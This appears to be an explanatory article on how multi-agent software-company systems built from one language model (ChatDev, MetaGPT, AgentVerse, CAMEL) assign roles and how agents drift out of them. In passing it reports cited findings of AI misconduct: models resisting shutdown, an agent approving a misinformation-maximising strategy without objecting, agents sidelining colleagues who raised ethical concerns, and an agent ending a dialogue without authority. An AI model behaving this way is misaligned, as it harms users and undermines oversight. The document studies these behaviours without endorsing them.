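# Role adherence and role violations in software-company agent systems built from one language model

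## What a role is when every employee is the same model

A software-company agent system is a program that takes a short request for a piece of software and passes it through a simulated staff, typically a chief executive, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Well-known examples are ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, which research groups released in 2023. Usually a single large language model plays every role. Such a model has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the program runs it repeatedly, each time with different instructions. The job titles come from human firms, but it is much less clear whether the "reviewer" keeps to reviewing, or whether reviewers and programmers diverge over time as departments do.

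The *underlying model* is the trained language model on which every agent in the system runs. It has one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to text. An *agent* is one run of that model with its own instructions, its own view of the work and sometimes its own tools. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use the word in nearly the same way, for "a single LLM given a role through a prompt". In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the work. In a simulated software company, the harness also implements the company's structure by determining which agent writes next and what each agent can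 read.

An agent's *context* is all the text it can see when it writes its next message, such as the client's request, earlier messages from other agents, and code. The *role prompt* is a standing instruction within the context that sets the agent's job and what it may do. It is usually a system message, which the operator places before the conversation.

### One request, two prompts

Suppose a team has a function that averages a list of scores by dividing their sum by their count. Someone sends it to a model with the request "Get this ready for release." In one run the system message reads: "You are a programmer. You write and change code. You do not approve your own work." In the other it reads: "You are a reviewer. You look for faults and describe them. You do not change the code." The programmer run will most likely return a new version of the function with an extra line to handle an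 empty list. The reviewer run will most likely return a sentence pointing out that an empty list makes the function divide by zero. Both answers draw on the same knowledge in the same weights, and swapping the system messages should swap the answers.

In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that a programmer agent with the role "prefer GUI design" wrote programs with a graphical interface, and that without the role it wrote programs that run only from the command line. A reviewer whose role was to be careful about bugs was more likely to find them, while one without the role gave general remarks that led to few changes. Qian and colleagues drew both observations from reading the dialogues and give no counts for them. In their notation, the two agents in each dialogue start with the same LLM and differ only in their system prompts. They write the pair as I = ρ(LLM, P_I) and A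 = ρ(LLM, P_A), where I is the instructor, A is the assistant, each P is a system prompt, and ρ, the "role customization operation", only assigns the system message.

Role prompts in working systems are longer than the ones in the example. ChatDev's cover the current subtask, the role, the available tools, the communication rules, the conditions for stopping and the behaviours to avoid. Those in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also give the agent's position in the system. Some prompts focus mostly on limits. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies groups of agents that discuss research ideas, and its "Branch Keeper" prompt tells the agent to keep several lines of thought going and forbids it to summarise everything into one answer. Role prompts are just as common outside multi-agent systems. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro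 Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained role or identity instructions.

Nothing in a role prompt forces the model to follow it. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Division of Labor* that in older multi-agent engineering, a role was formally defined apart from the agent that filled it. The rules lay outside the agents, and the system could make a violation impossible or punish it. Yang and colleagues call the role prompt the degenerate case of that tradition, because it states duties and limits in prose "with nothing to make them bind". In their own test team, the Planner has a duty to break the problem into parts and a limit that forbids it to state a final answer. They hold that the limits are what make the arrangement a division of labour, which seems right, since agents that also do each other's jobs are not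 dividing the work.

*Role adherence* means doing the work that the role prompt and workflow assign and staying within the limits they set. The reviewer in the example would violate its role by sending back a corrected function, even if the correction were good.

### What the copies share

The programmer and the reviewer have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge of programming languages, the same taste in code, and the same blind spots. If the model never learned about some security hole, the reviewer will not know about it either. Every role in the simulated firm also starts from the same default character, the helpful assistant that companies train chat models to act as. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite earlier work that finds this default identity in its own region of the model's activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes.

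A role prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured this change by taking a model's activations on a question under a role prompt and subtracting its activations on the same question under its default prompt. They did this thirty times for each of six occupational roles on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every resulting difference was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other, even though two of the roles, a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, were similar. So each role has a distinct effect on the activations while the prompt is present. This method cannot show whether any of that effect remains once the prompt is gone.

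Agents built from one model differ only in what lies outside it, most obviously their prompts. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), a study of how to route tasks among agents, uses five system prompts to turn one fixed DeepSeek-V3 model into five agents, including a "Planning-First Operator" and a "Code Implementation Specialist". *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent a personality, a set of core beliefs and a field of expertise, all generated by the language model itself.

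Context alone can distinguish one agent from another. Some of the agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) have identical prompts and differ only in which paragraph of the source material they read. Agents can also differ in their tools. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) separates roles that only name an identity from roles that give the agent a capability. For example, a tester that can run the program has a different role from one that can only read it. An agent's place in the workflow can also set it apart. In the team that Yang and colleagues studied, nothing goes out for evaluation until the Reviewer approves it, and no other agent has that power.

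Copies also cannot see one another's contexts unless the harness passes text between them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as one mind in a language model, treats this as the main objection to regarding all of a model's runs as a single persona, because the runs have no psychological connection and two of them can hold contradictory beliefs at once. This happens routinely in the simulated firm, for example when the programmer believes that a feature works while the tester has a log that proves otherwise.

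Developers could go further and give each role its own weights. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared training one shared add-on to the weights of Qwen3-8B with training a separate add-on for each of two roles, a searcher and a generator. The shared version did slightly better early on, but the separate version later overtook it and its lead kept growing. The paper attributes this to growing specialisation and less interference between the two jobs. Agents in a software-company system that runs on one fixed model cannot specialise in this way, because they all use the same unchanging weights.

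### Why it matters whether copies diverge

The departments of a human firm employ different people, who have different training and targets and can end up wanting different things for the company. Economists treat this as part of the principal-agent problem, the gap between what an employee pursues and what the owner wants. People who think about automated firms disagree on whether copies of one model would develop the same gap. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines companies with millions of copied AI workers and claims that this problem would not arise among them, though its author is only 25% sure that its overall picture is roughly right. Shen and colleagues, who built small consultancies and software teams out of single models, think that the failures they saw mirror those of human organisations, where information barriers and misaligned local incentives cause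 trouble even among well-meaning people. The owner of such a firm can treat a thousand agents as one employee if the essay is right, but otherwise dividing the work creates interests that nobody chose and that inspecting the underlying model alone would miss.

Agents with identical weights can still count as separate agents, depending on their goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on liability for AI agents, illustrates this with twins. If each twin wants only her own success, a court has to treat them as two people, but if each is content whenever either of them succeeds, they are for practical purposes one. The article calls a goal *indexical* when it counts as met only if the agent itself meets it. Two copies with the same indexical goal have different goals in effect, like two runners who each want to win the same race. For example, a tester with an indexical goal of finding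 a bug fails if the programmer finds it first, while a tester who only needs the bug found does not.

*How to Count AIs* cites one experiment that bears on which kind of goal present models have. Researchers at Palisade Research found that models which already resisted being shut down resisted more when the prompt said that the machine held the only copy of them. The article takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is weak evidence, because the same sentence of the prompt also warned that the model would never run again. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, raises the opposite worry, that copies an operator sets against each other as checks and balances might go on cooperating because each predicts cooperation from models like itself. Its author is unsure how far this idea goes, but for a firm that relies on one copy to review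 another, too little divergence could be as much of a problem as too much.

### Three tests

*Durable functional divergence* means differences between agents built from one model that correspond to their roles, persist after the role prompt is removed or the task ends, and take priority over the shared goal when the two conflict. The definition gives three tests: difference, persistence and priority. These tests were devised for this reference and are not established in the literature.

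Roles are different if behaviour varies with the role, which can be tested by giving the programmer and the reviewer the same material and comparing their responses. Role titles on the messages do not show that the roles differ. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may follow the intended division of labour or may solve the entire problem in every role. They count a round of work as collapsed when the Planner, the Executor and the Reviewer all assert their own final answers, since all three are then performing the same function.

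Persistence is harder to achieve. To test for it, one removes the role prompt or gives the agent a new job, then looks for traces of the old role. Ten years in accounting changes a person, but running a language model changes none of its weights, and van Duijn and colleagues describe such models as memory-less functions. Any lasting trace of a role must therefore be in text that the harness stores and feeds back to the model. ChatDev stores little such text. Agents see their running dialogue within a phase of the project, but only the agreed solutions pass to the next phase, so any habits a reviewer developed in the dialogue are lost. A role would be more likely to persist in a system that keeps long private memories for each agent.

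To tell whether an agent puts its role's function or the shared goal first, we need a case where the two conflict. Suppose the software is finished and correct, and the reviewer can keep acting as a reviewer only by finding another fault. Approving the software would then serve the firm, even though it would end the reviewer's work.

Each of the three tests is easy to pass alone. A one-line role prompt can produce difference, and a saved file of old instructions can produce persistence. A prompt can also dictate priority, as when the Branch Keeper follows its instructions by refusing to merge ideas even though its group badly needs one answer. An agent's behaviour would resemble that of a department with its own interests only if it passed all three tests at once and the preference shown in the priority test did not come from an instruction still in the agent's context.

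### Failing at a role and being devoted to it

A reviewer that rewrites the code or approves everything has failed at its role. Such failures are evidence that roles influence agents only weakly, which is nearly the opposite of departmental loyalty. A loyal reviewer would keep raising objections after its role prompt was removed, and would delay a sound release to do so. Perfect adherence is not evidence of loyalty either, since an agent that follows its prompt exactly may drop the role as soon as the prompt changes.

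Some conduct that looks like one department shutting out another can be explained more simply by how the work was divided. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Agents busy with their own sub-tasks ignored these emails and left the senders off later ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the loss of ethical constraints to the division of work, because each agent reasoned about a narrow piece of the problem and tended to lose constraints that weren't written into it. Agents with a view of the whole problem did raise concerns.

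Their software team's behaviour is even harder to explain as rivalry. The agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation in a news recommender and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. A department with a stake in its own work would have had good reason to object.

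Writing the missing constraint into the sub-task should help distinguish a narrow view from a separate interest. An agent that had merely lacked the constraint should change course, while an agent devoted to its function would still put that function first.

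## How ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse assign roles and hold agents to them

A role prompt describes an agent's job, but the harness determines what the agent reads, what it must hand over and when its turn ends. Each of these can help keep an agent in its role. ChatDev has its agents talk in pairs, MetaGPT has them exchange documents, and AgentVerse has one agent define the other agents' roles for each new task.

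### ChatDev's chain of conversations

ChatDev follows the waterfall model, in which a software team finishes each stage of a project before starting the next. Qian and colleagues use three phases: design, coding and testing. Coding consists of writing the code and then completing it. Testing consists of a review, in which an agent reads the code, and a system test, which runs it. Design and these four subtasks form a sequence called the *chat chain*. The agents' roles include chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester.

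Every subtask is a conversation between two agents. The *instructor* (I) gives instructions, and the *assistant* (A) replies with text or code that carries them out. As before, the agents differ only in their system messages. When they agree, the harness extracts the solution from their dialogue. Qian and colleagues write this as T = τ(C(I, A)), where T is the subtask's result, C is the dialogue and τ is the extraction. They use pairs because larger groups need more complicated rules about who talks to whom, and because two agents reach agreement more easily.

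An agent in ChatDev has a job title and a position in the conversation, and the position determines who gives instructions. A chief executive in the assistant's position has to follow its partner's instructions despite its title. The title doesn't guarantee the final say either. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe a chief product officer in ChatDev that ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement, which they class as disobeying a role. This was possible because the workflow did not give any agent the final say, and they later changed it to give that to the chief executive.

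The harness prompts the two agents only at the start of a subtask, and after that they exchange messages automatically. Their system prompts are mostly symmetrical and use inception prompting, a technique meant to stop agents from swapping roles or repeating instructions. In the later subtasks, ChatDev allows one deliberate role reversal, in which the assistant questions the instructor before answering. The role prompt stays in the context throughout, but it makes up less of what each agent reads as the dialogue grows.

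In ChatDev, a subtask ends after two code revisions in a row that change nothing, or after ten rounds of communication. The assistant can also signal agreement by opening its reply with a fixed marker, which shows the harness where the solution is. None of these rules requires the reviewer to be satisfied, so two unchanged revisions end a review even if the reviewer still has objections. The ten-round limit also restricts what can be learned about departmental loyalty from ChatDev's logs, since a reviewer that put fault-finding above the finished product could delay a release by ten rounds at most.

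### What passes from one phase to the next

As the first section mentioned, only agreed solutions pass from one phase to the next. Qian and colleagues call these solutions long-term memory and the dialogue of the current phase short-term memory. The instructor writes its next message from the dialogue so far, and the assistant writes its reply from the same dialogue plus the new instruction. If M^j is the full dialogue of phase j, then the long-term memory after phase i is

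τ(M^1) ∪ τ(M^2) ∪ … ∪ τ(M^i),

that is, the extracted solution of every phase so far. The next phase begins with this collection and a new prompt. One reason for the rule is practical, because the models of 2023 could not fit a whole project's conversation into their contexts. Qian and colleagues also argue that it keeps agents from being swamped with information and helps them concentrate on the task at hand.

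Their example is a request for Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. They don't print the dialogue, so what follows is an illustration based on the rules above.

Suppose that in the design phase the chief executive instructs the chief technology officer. The technology officer proposes a computer opponent, and the chief executive turns it down because the client asked only for a game. They settle on a desktop program in Python with a 15 by 15 board and two human players. The harness extracts this decision and drops the conversation, including the rejected proposal and the reason for rejecting it.

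The programmer therefore begins with the design decision and its own prompt, and cannot know that anyone discussed a computer opponent. It may well add one, since Qian and colleagues report that their agents often add features the client did not request, such as a graphical interface or a harder level of a game. The programmer has only the list of agreed features, and "two players" does not clearly forbid a computer from being one of them. Someone reading the whole log, however, would see the earlier discussion, and the programmer would seem to be overruling the chief executive.

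The first version of the code may contain an empty function where the check for five in a row should be, and the completion subtask is meant to fill such gaps. The reviewer then reads the code and might point out that the program never checks the diagonals. Unfinished methods were the most common subject of ChatDev's reviews, at 34.85% of the discussions between reviewer and programmer. In the system test, the tester reports the errors that appear when Python runs the program. The most common error was a missing module, at 45.76%.

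How much the tester knows about the review is less clear. According to the formulas, dialogue is discarded at the end of each phase. Review and system test belong to the same phase, so the tester could read the reviewer's objections. But Qian and colleagues also write that ChatDev shares only the solution of each *subtask*, in which case the tester would see the corrected code but not the discussion that led to it.

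Also, no single programmer agent stays with the project from start to finish. The system prompt includes the objectives of the current subtask, so the programmer that answers the tester has a different prompt from the one that wrote the first version. The two share a title, the model weights and the code. The later programmer has to work out from the code why a function looks odd, which a human programmer would remember.

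To measure what each stage contributes, Qian and colleagues stopped the chain at different points. The share of programs that ran rose from 74% after code completion to 81% after the review and 88% after the system test. Completeness, the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, fell slightly over the same stages, from 62.5% to 57.5% and then 56%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reviewer and tester roles, because each added stage also brings more rounds of revision, and the system test brings real error messages.

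### MetaGPT's documents

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) see free conversation between agents as a source of trouble. Their example is a product manager and an architect who greet each other and ask about lunch. They also compare a chain of conversations to the game of telephone, in which a message gets more distorted with each retelling. They instead use a *standard operating procedure*, a written routine that sets out who does what, in which order, and what each step must deliver.

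MetaGPT has five roles, each with a name, a goal, constraints and sometimes its own tools. For example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code. The Product Manager turns the client's request into a requirements document with goals, user stories, a survey of competing products and a list of requirements. The Architect uses this document to produce a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between the parts and a diagram of how they call one another. The Project Manager divides the design into tasks, one for each code file. The Engineer writes the files, and the QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes tests for them.

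Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT on Gomoku, with a computer opponent and several levels of difficulty. The agents in an early version wrote more specification (270 lines in three documents) than code (215 lines in five files). The run took about nine minutes and cost $1.27. A person then had to fix a dependency error and a web address that returned an access-denied error.

MetaGPT's agents publish their documents to a shared *message pool*, which every agent can read. Each role subscribes to the kinds of message it needs, so that its agent doesn't have to process everything in the pool. The Architect, for example, follows the Product Manager's requirements and mostly ignores what the QA Engineer writes. An agent starts work only after it has received all the documents it depends on. In the Gomoku project, an Engineer who needs to know whether the computer opponent should have three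 levels or five can check the requirements document instead of asking the Product Manager and waiting for a reply.

MetaGPT's arrangement keeps more of a project's reasoning than ChatDev's does, if the document format has a place for it. The user stories give reasons for features, and the Architect's document has a section on the implementation approach. But an agent can fill in a section without much thought. The Architect's format includes a heading for anything unclear, and in the example Hong and colleagues print, the entry is "The requirement is clear to me."

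In the same example, the QA Engineer delivered the document its role required, in the required format, but didn't do the job, because the tests cannot run as printed. The Engineer had written a class called ColorPicker and saved it in a file called color_picker.py. The QA Engineer's test file has the right structure and sensible tests, but the line that should import the class is only a comment, so the tests never load it. A note above that line suggests moving the class to a file called color_picker.py, where it already was.

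Hong and colleagues noticed a related problem in the first versions of MetaGPT, where agents reviewed code by reading it and missed errors. They therefore had the Engineer run its code, write and run unit tests, and compare any failures with the requirements and the design. The Engineer repeats this until the tests pass, up to three times. With this change, the average number of corrections that a person had to make fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per project. The change also gave the Engineer part of the QA Engineer's work. This was probably worth it for the quality of the software, but it blurs the boundary between the two jobs in the design itself, so an Engineer that writes tests is not violating its role.

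The main version of MetaGPT starts every project afresh. An appendix describes an experimental version in which each agent summarises the feedback from earlier projects and rewrites its own constraints before the next one. For example, an Engineer that had often failed to declare its dependencies might start with an extra instruction to do so. Agents in different roles could become more different over time, but the differences would be in their stored prompts. Hong and colleagues don't report how the rewritten constraints changed the agents' behaviour.

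### AgentVerse's recruiter

ChatDev and MetaGPT use roles that their developers wrote in advance. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, wanted to avoid this because writing roles by hand requires knowing the task beforehand. AgentVerse starts with a recruiter agent, which they compare to a human resources manager. The recruiter reads the goal and writes a short description of each expert needed, and the harness turns these descriptions into agents. In one demonstration, a group built a calculator program with suggestions from a user interface designer and a software tester.

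AgentVerse's recruiter chooses the kinds of expert but not their number. Chen and colleagues set the number at four for code completion and two for school mathematics, where they had found that additional reviewers were more likely to raise false objections and lead the group to a wrong answer. The recruiter must answer with a numbered list, and its prompt gives an electrical engineer, an economist and a lawyer as examples, whether the task is writing Python or solving a maths problem.

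After recruitment, the AgentVerse agents make a joint decision using one of two structures. In the *horizontal* structure, all the experts contribute proposals and the system combines them, which suits consulting and tasks that require several tools. In the *vertical* structure, one agent, the solver, proposes an answer and revises it until the other agents, who review it, agree or the rounds run out. Chen and colleagues use the vertical structure for code, where the group needs a single answer. In the *execution* stage, the agents carry out the decision, for example by running the code against tests. An evaluator then judges the result.

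The prompts for code completion make limited use of the recruited expertise. Only the reviewers' prompt has a slot for an expert description, while the solver's prompt just asks it to complete the code. The reviewers otherwise get the same instructions, so the prompt for a reviewer that the recruiter described as a security specialist differs by a single phrase from the prompt for one described as a database engineer.

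These instructions also require an AgentVerse reviewer to criticise the code and write out a corrected version. Writing the correction would break the role in many other systems. The reviewer in the first section's example, for instance, had to describe faults and leave the code alone. Under the same AgentVerse prompt, the reply should contain only Python code, so any criticism has to go in the comments. When the task is to write the next line of a conversation, AgentVerse's reviewers either agree without giving a reason or disagree and explain why. Anyone who counts role violations therefore has to check what each prompt requires, because a "reviewer" can have different jobs even within one system.

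If AgentVerse's evaluator finds the result inadequate, it sends feedback to the recruiter, which can change the team for the next round. ChatDev and MetaGPT keep the same team however badly a project goes. But AgentVerse's evaluator judges the group's answer, not whether each agent kept to its role. The recruiter could therefore drop an expert that did exactly what its prompt required, while an expert that ignored its role could stay because the answer happened to be right.

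It is also unclear how often the feedback affects recruitment in practice. Of the five recruiter prompts that Chen and colleagues print, only the one for tool use has a slot for advice from the previous round. The other four, including the one for code, contain the task and the number of experts the model may recruit. With these four, any change in the team would come from randomness in the model's output, unless the program supplies the feedback another way.

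The experts can also correct each other. Chen and colleagues had agents play the building game Minecraft, skipping recruitment and describing every agent as an experienced Minecraft player. The agents divided the work by discussion, and another agent then extracted each player's assignment from the conversation. In one case, all the players had to collect leather, but one of them, Charlie, began making things the group did not need. Alice and Bob criticised this at the next discussion, and Charlie went back to the task. All three had the same role description, so the assignment Charlie had strayed from came from the conversation.

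*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) describes AgentVerse as strictly sequential, with recruitment, decision and execution in a fixed order and no scheduler that lets agents work independently. The recruiter can therefore choose different agents each time, but the program fixes the positions they fill.

### When the recruiter gets the list wrong

The harness has to read the recruiter's list before it can create any agents, so a formatting error in the list can stop the whole process. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *MASLab*, when they rebuilt more than twenty multi-agent methods in one shared codebase and tested them on the same questions. With two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, AgentVerse did much worse than the other methods on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge.

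They then sorted the 14B model's incorrect outputs into wrong answers and format errors, meaning runs in which AgentVerse gave no final answer because some agent had not used the required format. Format errors made up 52.89% of the incorrect outputs on MMLU-Pro and 57.44% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They report 22.34% for a third test, GPQA-Diamond, but the shares for that test add up to 102%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Because all these figures are shares of incorrect outputs, they don't show how often format errors occurred across all runs.

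Huang and colleagues give recruitment, where the model must list a set number of agents in a set format, as their main example of format errors, but they do not say how many of the errors happened at that step. Model size seems to matter a great deal. With the 72B model of the same family, AgentVerse scored 72.0 on MMLU-Pro, while the model alone scored 69.8. Huang and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind may need a minimum level of language ability to be useful.

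In AgentVerse, a recruiter's reply can fail completely because it names three well-chosen people in a paragraph instead of a numbered list. A human manager would hire the three people from the same reply. These errors show whether a model can produce the format a program expects, but not whether it understands what a recruiter is for or is inclined to do something else.

### What carries the role

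The three systems put the burden of holding an agent to its role in different places.

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the role | The developers, in advance | The developers, in advance | A recruiter agent, for each task |
| What the agent hands over | A message, from which the harness extracts a solution | A document in the format for its role | A proposal, a review or the result of a sub-task |
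| What the agent reads | The current dialogue and earlier solutions | The messages to which its role subscribes | The task and the group's proposals or discussion |
| What ends the work | Agreement, two unchanged revisions or ten rounds | A finished document, or for the Engineer passing tests or three retries | Agreement or a limit on rounds, then the evaluator's verdict |

ChatDev relies most heavily on the prompt to keep agents in their roles. Its chat chain guarantees that a reviewer agent takes part at the right moment, but what the agent does then depends on its prompt and the conversation. If the reviewer starts writing the program itself, no rule that Qian and colleagues describe would stop it.

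MetaGPT relies more on document formats and message routing to hold agents to their roles. The Engineer depends on the Architect's design and would not start without it, so skipping a role altogether is hard. A poor design in the right format would still go through, as the unusable tests did in the printed example.

In AgentVerse, an agent gets its expertise from the recruiter's description and its function from its position as solver, reviewer or evaluator. Swapping two reviewers' descriptions would leave the workflow unchanged, but swapping the solver with a reviewer would give each agent a different task, reply format and effect on the final answer.

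Staying in role is stronger evidence that a role prompt influences an agent when the agent could have done something else. An Architect in MetaGPT that produces a design in every project may do so only because the workflow gives it no other task. A ChatDev reviewer that keeps reviewing through a long conversation is better evidence that the role prompt has some influence, because it could have done other things in that conversation.

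MetaGPT's and ChatDev's developers each compared the two systems and found their own better. Hong and colleagues scored programs from 1 for complete failure to 4 for flawless, and on seven tasks MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues ran both systems on ChatGPT-3.5 with their own set of requests, and 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against about 41% of MetaGPT's. The underlying model might explain part of the disagreement. On five tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 but only 2.8 with GPT-3.5, and 1.4 with an open model, Deepseek Coder 33B. The two teams also chose different tasks and measures. Neither measured how often agents left their roles, so even if their results had agreed, they would not show whether MetaGPT's documents or ChatDev's conversations hold agents to their work better.

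### The frameworks since 2023

DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, extended the simulated firm into a marketplace called AgentStore, where users can subscribe to individual agents, pay according to use and combine them into teams. Hong and colleagues describe agents there that offer services at listed prices to both people and other agents. An agent's role in such a market is more like an outside contractor's than an employee's, since the same agent can work for many teams.

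Research has moved from roles written by developers towards systems that adapt roles and workflows to the task. Huang and colleagues, who describe this shift, class the roles in ChatDev and MetaGPT as fixed and those in AgentVerse as dynamic. EvoMAC, a later system for writing software, has dynamic roles and also changes which agents communicate with each other. MAS-GPT, a language model trained to write the program for an entire multi-agent system in response to each request, goes further than AgentVerse's recruiter because it produces the harness as well as the roles.

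Researchers now routinely use the older frameworks to study how such systems fail. For their 2025 study, Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on models released after the frameworks, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and also ran MetaGPT on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 1,642 logs in their collection, 330 come from ChatDev and 430 from MetaGPT, together almost half. The collection covers seven frameworks but not AgentVerse, so it can't show whether agents keep to roles that another agent has written for them.

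## How dialogue pulls agents out of role

ChatDev depends on conversation more than MetaGPT or AgentVerse does, and its developers expected conversation to cause problems. They drew on CAMEL, an earlier system in which two agents take on roles and solve a task by talking to each other. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways in which such conversations break down and presents prompt rules meant to prevent these failures. ChatDev adopted those rules.

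### Four failures in CAMEL

A person gives CAMEL an idea, such as a trading bot, and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. A separate agent makes the idea more specific, for example a bot that reads social media comments about a stock and trades on their tone. The trader, which CAMEL calls the AI user, then gives instructions, and the programmer, the AI assistant, carries them out. The trader and the programmer both run on GPT-3.5-turbo.

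The trader reads the conversation so far, M_t, and writes the next instruction, I_{t+1} = U(M_t). The programmer reads that conversation and the new instruction, then writes a solution, S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}). No human takes part after the start, so one agent's mistake becomes part of what both agents read next.

When this works, the trader asks for the necessary software libraries and the programmer replies with the commands to install them. The invented lines below show how the same project could go wrong.

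In *role flipping*, the agents swap positions. The programmer writes "Now connect the bot to your brokerage account," and the trader answers "Done. What should I do next?" Li, Hammoud and colleagues found that flipping typically began when the assistant gave an instruction, which the user sometimes obeyed.

The assistant can also *repeat the instruction*. The trader writes "Define a function that scores the tone of a post," and the programmer replies with the same sentence. Neither agent has taken the other's job, but the programmer hasn't written the function.

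A *flake reply* is an empty promise, such as "I will write the function right away" with no function after it.

The last failure is an *infinite loop* of pleasantries. The trader thanks the programmer, the programmer wishes the trader luck, the trader says goodbye, and so on. In some cases the agents seemed to recognise the loop but didn't break out of it.

Li, Hammoud and colleagues noticed these failures in conversations that CAMEL had generated. One of their datasets contains 25,000 conversations, covering ten tasks for each pairing of 50 assistant roles and 50 user roles, but their description of the failures does not include frequencies. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) later examined role flipping and digression, among other anomalies, in conversations between language models.

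### Inception prompting

In CAMEL, as in ChatDev, people write prompts only for the start of a conversation, so those prompts have to prevent all four failures. Li, Hammoud and colleagues call this approach *inception prompting*.

The programmer's system message is written as if by the trader. It names both roles and continues, "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" Each of the programmer's replies must begin with "Solution" and be specific, which leaves less room for empty promises. Each must also end by asking for the next request, which keeps the work moving. The programmer must decline any instruction it can't carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons, so a refusal can be part of the role.

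The trader must give one instruction at a time and may not ask questions. When the task is complete, it must reply with a single fixed word that ends the conversation. This rule addresses the loops of thanks and goodbyes. None of the rules mentions repeated instructions.

CAMEL's harness also ends the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, which counts as a role reversal, or if the user gives none for three rounds. Other limits end it at 40 messages or when an agent reaches the model's token limit. These checks suggest that the developers did not trust the prompts to prevent every lapse. Because the harness ends the conversation at a role reversal, readers can't tell from the transcripts whether the agents would have recovered.

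CAMEL's main evaluation does not isolate the effect of the rules. For 100 tasks, GPT-4 summarised the agents' conversation into a final solution, and human judges compared it with a single answer from GPT-3.5-turbo. The judges preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of votes. This supports the system as a whole, including GPT-4's summary. A better test of inception prompting would compare these conversations with ones that use the same roles but have no rule against role flipping.

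### When the assistant is supposed to ask

Li, Hammoud and colleagues warn that an assistant's questions can contribute to role flipping. ChatDev's deliberate role reversal relies on such questions. Qian and colleagues introduced this reversal, which they call *communicative dehallucination*, because agents given vague instructions often wrote incomplete or faulty code.

In their notation, I → A means that the instructor instructs the assistant, and A ⇝ I means that the assistant responds with a solution. An ordinary exchange is

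⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩,

and the version with questions is

⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩, A ⇝ I⟩.

Each bracketed sequence can repeat. Suppose a tester tells a programmer to fix a missing dependency. The programmer asks for the dependency's exact name and the class that uses it, the tester supplies both, and the programmer corrects the code.

In the two middle messages, the assistant directs the instructor, as in an accidental flip. But the workflow calls for this exchange, and the programmer still has to give the tester a correction at the end. In an accidental flip, the agents lose track of the original instruction, and the tester may write the correction instead of the programmer. A reader who saw only the programmer's question and the tester's answer could not tell the two cases apart.

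### The role prompt in a longer conversation

An agent may leave its role because the role prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether agents follow their prompts less over time. They gave two copies of the same chatbot different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require every reply to be in French, and the other might require every reply to be joyful.

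Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, each with a matching question and a short program to score the answer. One program, for instance, estimated the probability that the answer was in French. To test a copy of the model at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with the matching question and scored the answer. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations. They found that LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompt, and they also report drift in GPT-3.5-turbo.

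Li, Liu and colleagues propose an explanation based on *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it writes the next token (a word or part of a word). Many attention heads do this weighing in parallel, and each head's weights add up to one. The researchers write π(t) for the total weight on the system prompt when the context contains t tokens. If a head weighed all tokens equally, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a context of 4,000.

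They tracked π(t) in one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations and saw a different pattern. The weight stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a message and dropped sharply between its turns. This suggests that length alone doesn't reduce attention to the prompt, and that the partner's text reduces it more than the model's own text does.

Li, Liu and colleagues offer a geometric argument for the same pattern. They represent each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions and assume that the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone. In their simplified model, the tokens the agent generates stay close to that cone. Its partner's tokens can point elsewhere and widen the cone, so the prompt accounts for a smaller part of it. The argument omits several parts of a real network, and one step treats the partner's tokens as random. A reviewer's comments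 on a programmer's code are not random, so the argument may overstate how much they widen the cone.

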